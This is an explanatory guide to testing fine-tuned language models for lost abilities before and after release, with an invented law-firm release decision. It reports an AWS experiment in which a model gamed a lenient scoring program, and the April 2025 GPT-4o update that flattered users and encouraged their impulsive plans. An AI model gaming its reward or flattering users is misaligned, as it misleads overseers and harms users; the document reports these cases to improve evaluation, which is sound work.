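AWS gives advice for reinforcement fine-tuning, which is reinforcement learning with a customer's own scoring program or judge model. Its *RFT evaluation* tells customers to test before, during and after training, and to look for side effects such as lower factuality, longer answers or worse performance on other tasks. Its *Model evaluation* adds that test prompts must stay out of the training data, stay the same between rounds, and include prompts that caused earlier failures. A single command runs the original and trained models side by side.

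AWS's *Best practices for multi-turn reinforcement learning in Amazon SageMaker AI* recommends writing an independent test of success before writing the program that scores training. In one of AWS's own experiments, a model had to carry out business procedures and put its answer inside a particular tag, but the scoring program also gave credit for a different tag. The model learned to drop the correct tag, so its training score rose while its benchmark score fell. AWS's evaluation service would also have given credit for the wrong tag, because it uses the customer's own scoring program.

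These checks mostly measure the task the model trained on. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues) found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can also weaken other skills in open reasoning models. As a rough guide, AWS treats a model that scores 0.8 or more as ready for deployment, but it tells customers to set their own thresholds. The score applies to the customer's own task, so a model adapted to work on contracts could score 0.9 even if it had lost its ability to use Portuguese.

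AWS staff describe such a contract model in a case study republished by HKU SPACE as *Reinforcement fine-tuning with LLM-as-a-judge*. They recommend running the least expensive checks first. A program checks format, length, language and prohibited content, and then a judge model scores the answer's content. People review a sample to catch the judge's errors, and the judge is also tested on a set of known good and bad answers.

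The trained model scored 4.33 out of 5 for its comments on contracts and always produced valid formatting. The score counts only the best of several comments on each contract, so a lawyer reading all of them would see lower quality. The study reports no scores for general capabilities, although another AWS post on HKU SPACE's site warns that training all of a model's weights can weaken its instruction following, reasoning and broad knowledge.

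OpenAI checked general ability in a March 2026 experiment, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the final training, the researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. After all three went through the same reasoning training, they did not differ significantly on GPQA Diamond or on programming contest problems.

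The third model is a good control because the extra documents were the only planned difference. But GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so it can miss losses of several points, and the two tests don't cover other languages, tool use or following instructions. No release depended on the result, so OpenAI had no reason to set a rule for blocking one. The developers of the legal model Thomson published a much broader comparison, which shows that the model's coding got worse.

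### Three layers of testing

A team can't run 20,000 prompts and have lawyers read the answers every time it saves a checkpoint. It can divide the work into three layers:

| Layer | When | Content | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check | At each saved checkpoint | About 300 prompts for each important ability | Continue or stop the run |
| Full comparison | For each release candidate | Every gate, with enough items for its margin | Pass, fail or undecided |
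| Human reading | After each full comparison | Lost answers, newly harmful answers and a sample of the rest | Accept the result, correct the scoring or hold the release |

With 300 prompts and a flip rate of 10%, a one-sided test at the 5% level detects a true loss of five points about 86% of the time, but a loss of two points about 29% of the time. The quick check is therefore good enough for deciding to stop a badly damaged run, but it misses small losses too often to be the basis for approving a release. It should start early in training because severe forgetting can begin then, as *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) reports.

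Researchers tested how small a quick check can be. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on chemistry questions, tool use and bar exam questions, varying the learning rate and batch size. For each domain, they picked the checkpoint with the highest sum of domain gain and average score on nine general abilities. When they used only three of the nine (MMLU, mathematics and refusal of harmful prompts), they selected the same checkpoints for tool use and the bar exam.

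This result is encouraging, but Joshi and colleagues chose the three tests from 23 combinations that had worked on the chemistry task, and only 12 of the 23 gave exactly the same choices on the other two tasks. The nine abilities didn't include other languages or long documents. Choosing the checkpoint with the best average is also easier than noticing that one ability has collapsed, so a legal team still needs a small test for each ability it must keep.

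The quick check has to include tests that the model answers in writing. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, most of the losses appeared in these tests, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly steady. *Slimming Down LLMs Without Losing Their Minds* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which fine-tuning took a Llama model with 1 billion weights from 45.2% to 45.6% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sentence endings, but from 33.5% to 3.7% on GSM8K, a set of math problems with written answers.

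Training statistics can't replace these tests. Joshi and colleagues tracked how far the weights moved and how well the model predicted its training examples, but neither differed noticeably between the runs with severe forgetting and the other runs.

In the third layer, people read about 100 lost answers from each gate that failed or nearly failed, without knowing which model wrote which response. They also need to read every newly harmful answer. They read some gained answers too, since a scoring fault can produce false gains as easily as false losses.

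### Frozen settings and stored results

*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the same testing software and settings for the original model and every checkpoint. For IFEval, it sets the temperature to zero, limits responses to 1,280 tokens and averages two strict scores. But it gives the software version only as "v0.4.x" and leaves other options at their defaults, which can change between versions. A team should record the exact version and save the complete settings file.

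The record for each run should identify:

- the weights of both models and the template that turns a conversation into model input
- the prompts, worked examples and system instructions
- the temperature, length limit and number of attempts
- the serving software, type of chip and number format
- the scoring program, plus the judge model and its instructions

The team should also store a row for every item, with the full response, the extracted answer, the score and whether the response hit the length limit. It can then count lost answers, regroup them by topic and rescore old responses if it finds a fault in the parser. For 20,000 prompts, two models and an average of 600 tokens per response, the rows take up about 100 megabytes. The team can reuse the original model's responses when testing later candidates until the setup changes.

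Besides public benchmarks, the suite needs private items from the team's own work, with client details removed, that few people can open and no training program can access. Prompts from past failures belong in a separate list. They are worth keeping because a fault that has returned once may return again, but they aren't a random sample. If the team chose them because the original model failed on them, that model's score on the list was already low, so the list can't show whether general ability has fallen.

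### Keeping tuning and release tests apart

Each time a team uses a test to choose between checkpoints, the winner's score becomes less trustworthy. Suppose a team trains 21 equally good models and tests each on 1,000 items, with a standard error of one point. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring model will appear, on average, about 1.9 points better than it is, which is nearly all of a two-point margin.

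Joshi and colleagues split most benchmarks in two, using one half to choose the settings and the other to report results. They used all 97 tool-use items for both purposes because there were too few to split, so the tool-use results may be slightly too high. A company with so few items should write more before using them to decide whether a model passes.

The safest approach is to reserve a third set of items for release decisions. The team runs this set once on each candidate and logs every attempt, including failures. If developers read the items that the model got right before adaptation but now gets wrong, and use them to improve the training data, the team moves those items to the tuning set and replaces them before testing the next candidate.

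Staff time is likely to cost more than computing. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, running two models on the 20,000 prompts above costs about $48. If the models reason for 10,000 tokens per answer, the run costs about $800. Reading 300 pairs of answers at five minutes each takes 25 hours, or $2,500 at $100 an hour, not including the time spent writing private items.

### An invented release decision

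In this invented example, a law firm with offices in London and Lisbon fine-tunes a general model on English memos. Before testing, the firm writes down that the new model must score at least three points higher than the original on legal tasks, sets a margin for each of the other tests, and names the partner who will sign the decision. A harmful request counts as "lost" if the original model handled it safely and the adapted model doesn't, and a harmless lookalike counts as lost if only the adapted model refuses it.

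| Test | Items | Lost | Gained | Loss in points | Lower to upper limit | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal tasks | 1,600 | 112 | 208 | −6.0 | −7.8 to −4.2 | Gain of at least 3 | Pass |
| Reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 12,032 | 842 | 722 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Loss below 2 | Pass |
| IFEval | 541 | 38 | 27 | 2.0 | −0.4 to 4.5 | Loss below 2 | Undecided |
| Portuguese | 1,600 | 184 | 88 | 6.0 | 4.3 to 7.7 | Loss below 2 | Fail |
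| Tool use | 900 | 36 | 34 | 0.2 | −1.3 to 1.8 | Loss below 3 | Pass |
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 7 | 6 | 0.1 | −0.5 to 0.8 | Loss below 1 | Pass |
| Harmless lookalikes | 1,000 | 26 | 22 | 0.4 | −0.7 to 1.5 | Loss below 2 | Pass |

In Portuguese, 184 answers went from right to wrong and 88 from wrong to right, so the model's score fell by 96/1,600, or 6.0 points. The flip rate is 272/1,600, or 17%. Subtracting 1.645 × √(0.17/1,600), or 1.7 points, from the drop gives a lower limit of 4.3 points, which is still above the margin. The limits for harmful requests come from a score test for paired results, because only 13 answers changed.

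The partner blocks the release. The six-point gain in legal work can't make up for the loss in Portuguese, because lawyers in Lisbon would bear it and the firm had agreed to protect the model's Portuguese. Pooling the four general tests would have shown a loss of only 1.5 points, which is much easier to overlook. Someone suggests releasing the model in London only, but the IFEval result is still undecided, and the firm's document software depends on exact formatting.

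The team first reruns some Portuguese prompts on both models to rule out a server fault. Then two lawyers read 100 of the 184 lost answers. In 58, the model replied in English, in 24 it left out a required point, and in 18 it got the law or a fact wrong. The scoring was therefore right, and the most likely cause is that all the training examples were in English.

For the next candidate, the team lowers the learning rate and mixes the original model's own answers to general prompts in both languages into the training data. The team won't know which change helped, but the firm needs a working model more than an explanation. Because the lawyers have studied the lost answers, the team replaces all 1,600 Portuguese prompts with unseen ones. It also adds 1,059 prompts to IFEval, for a total of 1,600.

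The second candidate gains 5.0 points on legal tasks, with limits of 3.2 and 6.8. In Portuguese it loses 88 answers and gains 80, a net loss of 0.5 points with an upper limit of 1.8. On the larger instruction test it loses 72 and gains 64, also a net loss of 0.5 points, with an upper limit of 1.7. Like the first candidate, it passes the other four tests. It also passes Portuguese versions of both safety tests, which the team had not run on the first candidate because that candidate had already failed. The lawyers find no severe harm in the newly harmful answers, and the partner approves the release.

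If the second candidate had also failed, the firm could have tried another repair, such as distillation from the original model, or kept the original model and supplied the relevant memos with each question. It is reasonable to abandon a fine-tuned model that fails a regression test, especially if the gain in the domain is small.

### Training with a lower learning rate

The learning rate is a good setting to change first after a failed gate, because changing it requires no new data. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on about 10,000 worked medical calculations, such as a patient's risk of stroke. The table compares a higher learning rate (0.000005) with a lower one (0.000001). The general score is the average of IFEval, GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval, but Gemma's score excludes HumanEval.

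| Model | Medical, higher rate | Medical, lower rate | General, higher rate | General, lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 54.6% | 49.5% | 33.4% | 62.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 57.8% | 54.8% | 54.3% | 78.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.1% | 55.9% | 26.6% | 67.3% |
| Average | 55.8% | 53.4% | 38.1% | 69.2% |

On average, models trained at the lower rate scored 2.4 points lower on the medical test and 31 points higher on general ability than those trained at the higher rate. The smallest model scored five points lower on the medical test, which some hospitals would consider too much. Lin and colleagues chose each checkpoint by its medical score alone, so a team that also tracked general scores might have found a checkpoint at the higher rate that lost less general ability. These differences are between two ways of training, so a team would still have to compare the better one with the original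 model at the gate.

Their mathematical explanation gives an upper bound on the general loss:

general loss ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

Here Δ is the improvement wanted in the domain, λ is the size of each step, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data. Loss and improvement are measured by how well the model predicts text, not by benchmark scores. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged, so the bound doesn't fall to zero. The actual loss can be much smaller than this upper bound.

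In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), training a Qwen 3 model on Galician lowered its average on four general tests by 14.3 points at the usual learning rate and 0.7 points at a small one. But the model learned less Galician at the small rate, scoring 77.5% in head-to-head comparisons with the original model, compared with 89.0% at the usual rate.

A lower learning rate can also do more harm. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) describes briefly training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base model on reasoning examples at two learning rates. The model's IFEval score fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at the higher rate and to 40.5% at the lower one. A second pass through the data at the lower rate barely helped. Lin and colleagues also found that a very low rate hindered a coding model learning mathematics. With LoRA, their lower rate left the medical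 score at only 18.1%, so a rate that suits one training method may be far too low for another.

The bar exam results in Joshi and colleagues show that legal training can reduce general ability. When they limited the average general loss to two points, supervised fine-tuning gained only 7.3 points on the exam. Without that limit, it gained 23.3 points but lost 9.9 in general ability. The trade-off was much smaller on the chemistry task, where a gain of 34.6 points came with a general loss of only 1.4.

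Joshi and colleagues also tried a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the model that can see the example answer. With a limit of three points, this method gained 18.5 points on the bar exam, while supervised fine-tuning still gained 7.3. A company shouldn't copy their limit directly into a gate, because it applies to an average of nine abilities, so one could fall by 18 points if the other eight stayed the same.

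Joshi and colleagues propose a simple search for a good rate that avoids testing all 21 combinations. A team starts in the middle of its list of rates, then tries lower ones if the general loss exceeds two points and higher ones otherwise. In a check against the full results, the search took four training runs per task, found the best setting for two of the three tasks, and came within 2.7 points of the best result on the bar exam.

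### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A model can pass its tests and still be worse for users. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. Domain adaptation is a different kind of update, but it also trains a working model further, so it could cause the same failure.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of release checks. Staff ran test sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality, experts tried the model by hand, and safety tests mainly measured whether the model would help with malicious requests. In an A/B test, a small group of users received the new model, and their reactions were compared with those of another group. Only the safety tests could block a release directly, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy.

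The test scores were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision. Users' approval was a poor guide because people can enjoy flattery that doesn't help them. OpenAI had also trained the model on users' approval, through a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

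OpenAI thinks the problem may have been caused by a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. A team that tests a new dataset, a new reward and a merged adapter separately therefore also has to test the final model with all three.

A regression suite can include prompts in which users propose bad plans or ask for praise they haven't earned. A law firm, for example, could write 500 cases in which a client with a weak claim wants to hear that it will succeed, and count how often each model agrees. OpenAI has said it will block releases over behaviour problems such as deception or unreliability, even based on testers' judgement when other measures look good. A smaller team could adopt the same rule by letting any expert reader hold a release until someone has investigated the objection.

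### Faults outside the model

The three server faults mentioned earlier caused Anthropic's quality problems in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the first complaints, in early August, were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in user feedback. The company didn't open an investigation until late August. Its *Model output quality* (2025), a page of status updates, records that the company had fixed all three by September 12 and closed the incident on September 17.

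The faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints didn't suggest a single cause. Anthropic admits that it relied too much on noisy tests and had no clear way to connect complaints to recent changes. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff didn't immediately link them to a routine change in how the company distributed requests among servers.

In spring 2026, a similar problem arose in the products built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three changes that affected its coding tool and two related products. One change, quoted in Willison (2026), was meant to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software deleted it again on every later turn, which made the model seem forgetful and repetitive.

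InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that each of the three changes behind the complaints affected a different share of users on its own schedule. Nolan's *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026) covered the complaints in Fortune on April 14, and Anthropic had fixed all three problems by April 20. Programs that called the model directly were unaffected, so a regression suite that sent it single prompts would not have detected the problems.

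Neither Anthropic case involved new training, but an adapted model also runs on servers and inside products that can fail in these ways.

### Checks after release

**Teams can test the live service with fixed prompts.** After the 2025 faults, Anthropic decided to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. The law firm could send 500 prompts a day through the same servers its lawyers use and record which server answered each one. If a fault hit a tenth of requests and lowered accuracy on them by 30 points, the overall score would fall by only three points, which the firm might dismiss as noise. But when it grouped the results by server, it would see about 15 extra wrong answers among the 50 responses from the faulty servers.

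The firm also has to test the whole product, including the search tool, stored conversations and system instructions. To catch the 2026 deletion bug, a test would have had to leave a session idle for over an hour and then continue it for several turns.

Daily tests need a strict threshold for raising an alarm. With 20 tests a day at the 5% significance level, an unchanged model would set off about one false alarm a day, compared with about seven a year at the 0.1% level. After an alarm, the team should run the test again with new prompts. If the second run confirms the drop, the team can run the stored weights on a separate server. If the weights still produce the old scores there, they aren't the cause of the drop.

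The team should keep complaints alongside a dated log of every change to the model, prompts, servers and product. If complaints suddenly rise, the team can then see which recent changes might have caused it. The team should also read complaints as well as count them. Users who like an agreeable answer won't report it, but reading a weekly sample of ordinary conversations, with users' permission, can reveal problems that users haven't noticed.

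A gradual release limits how many people a missed fault can affect. The firm might give the new model to 5% of its lawyers, including some in Lisbon, for two weeks before everyone gets it. Such a trial can find common problems but can easily miss rare ones. If one conversation in 2,000 goes badly wrong, a trial of 1,000 conversations has about a 61% chance of including no such conversation.

The team must also be able to restore the previous model if a release goes wrong. OpenAI noticed the GPT-4o problem within about two days of completing the release, changed the model's system instructions that Sunday night and on Monday began a rollback that took around 24 hours. A team should keep the previous model, its prompts and its serving software ready to run, decide in advance who can order the switch, and practise it before a release. The team then turns every confirmed failure into a test for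 the next candidate.
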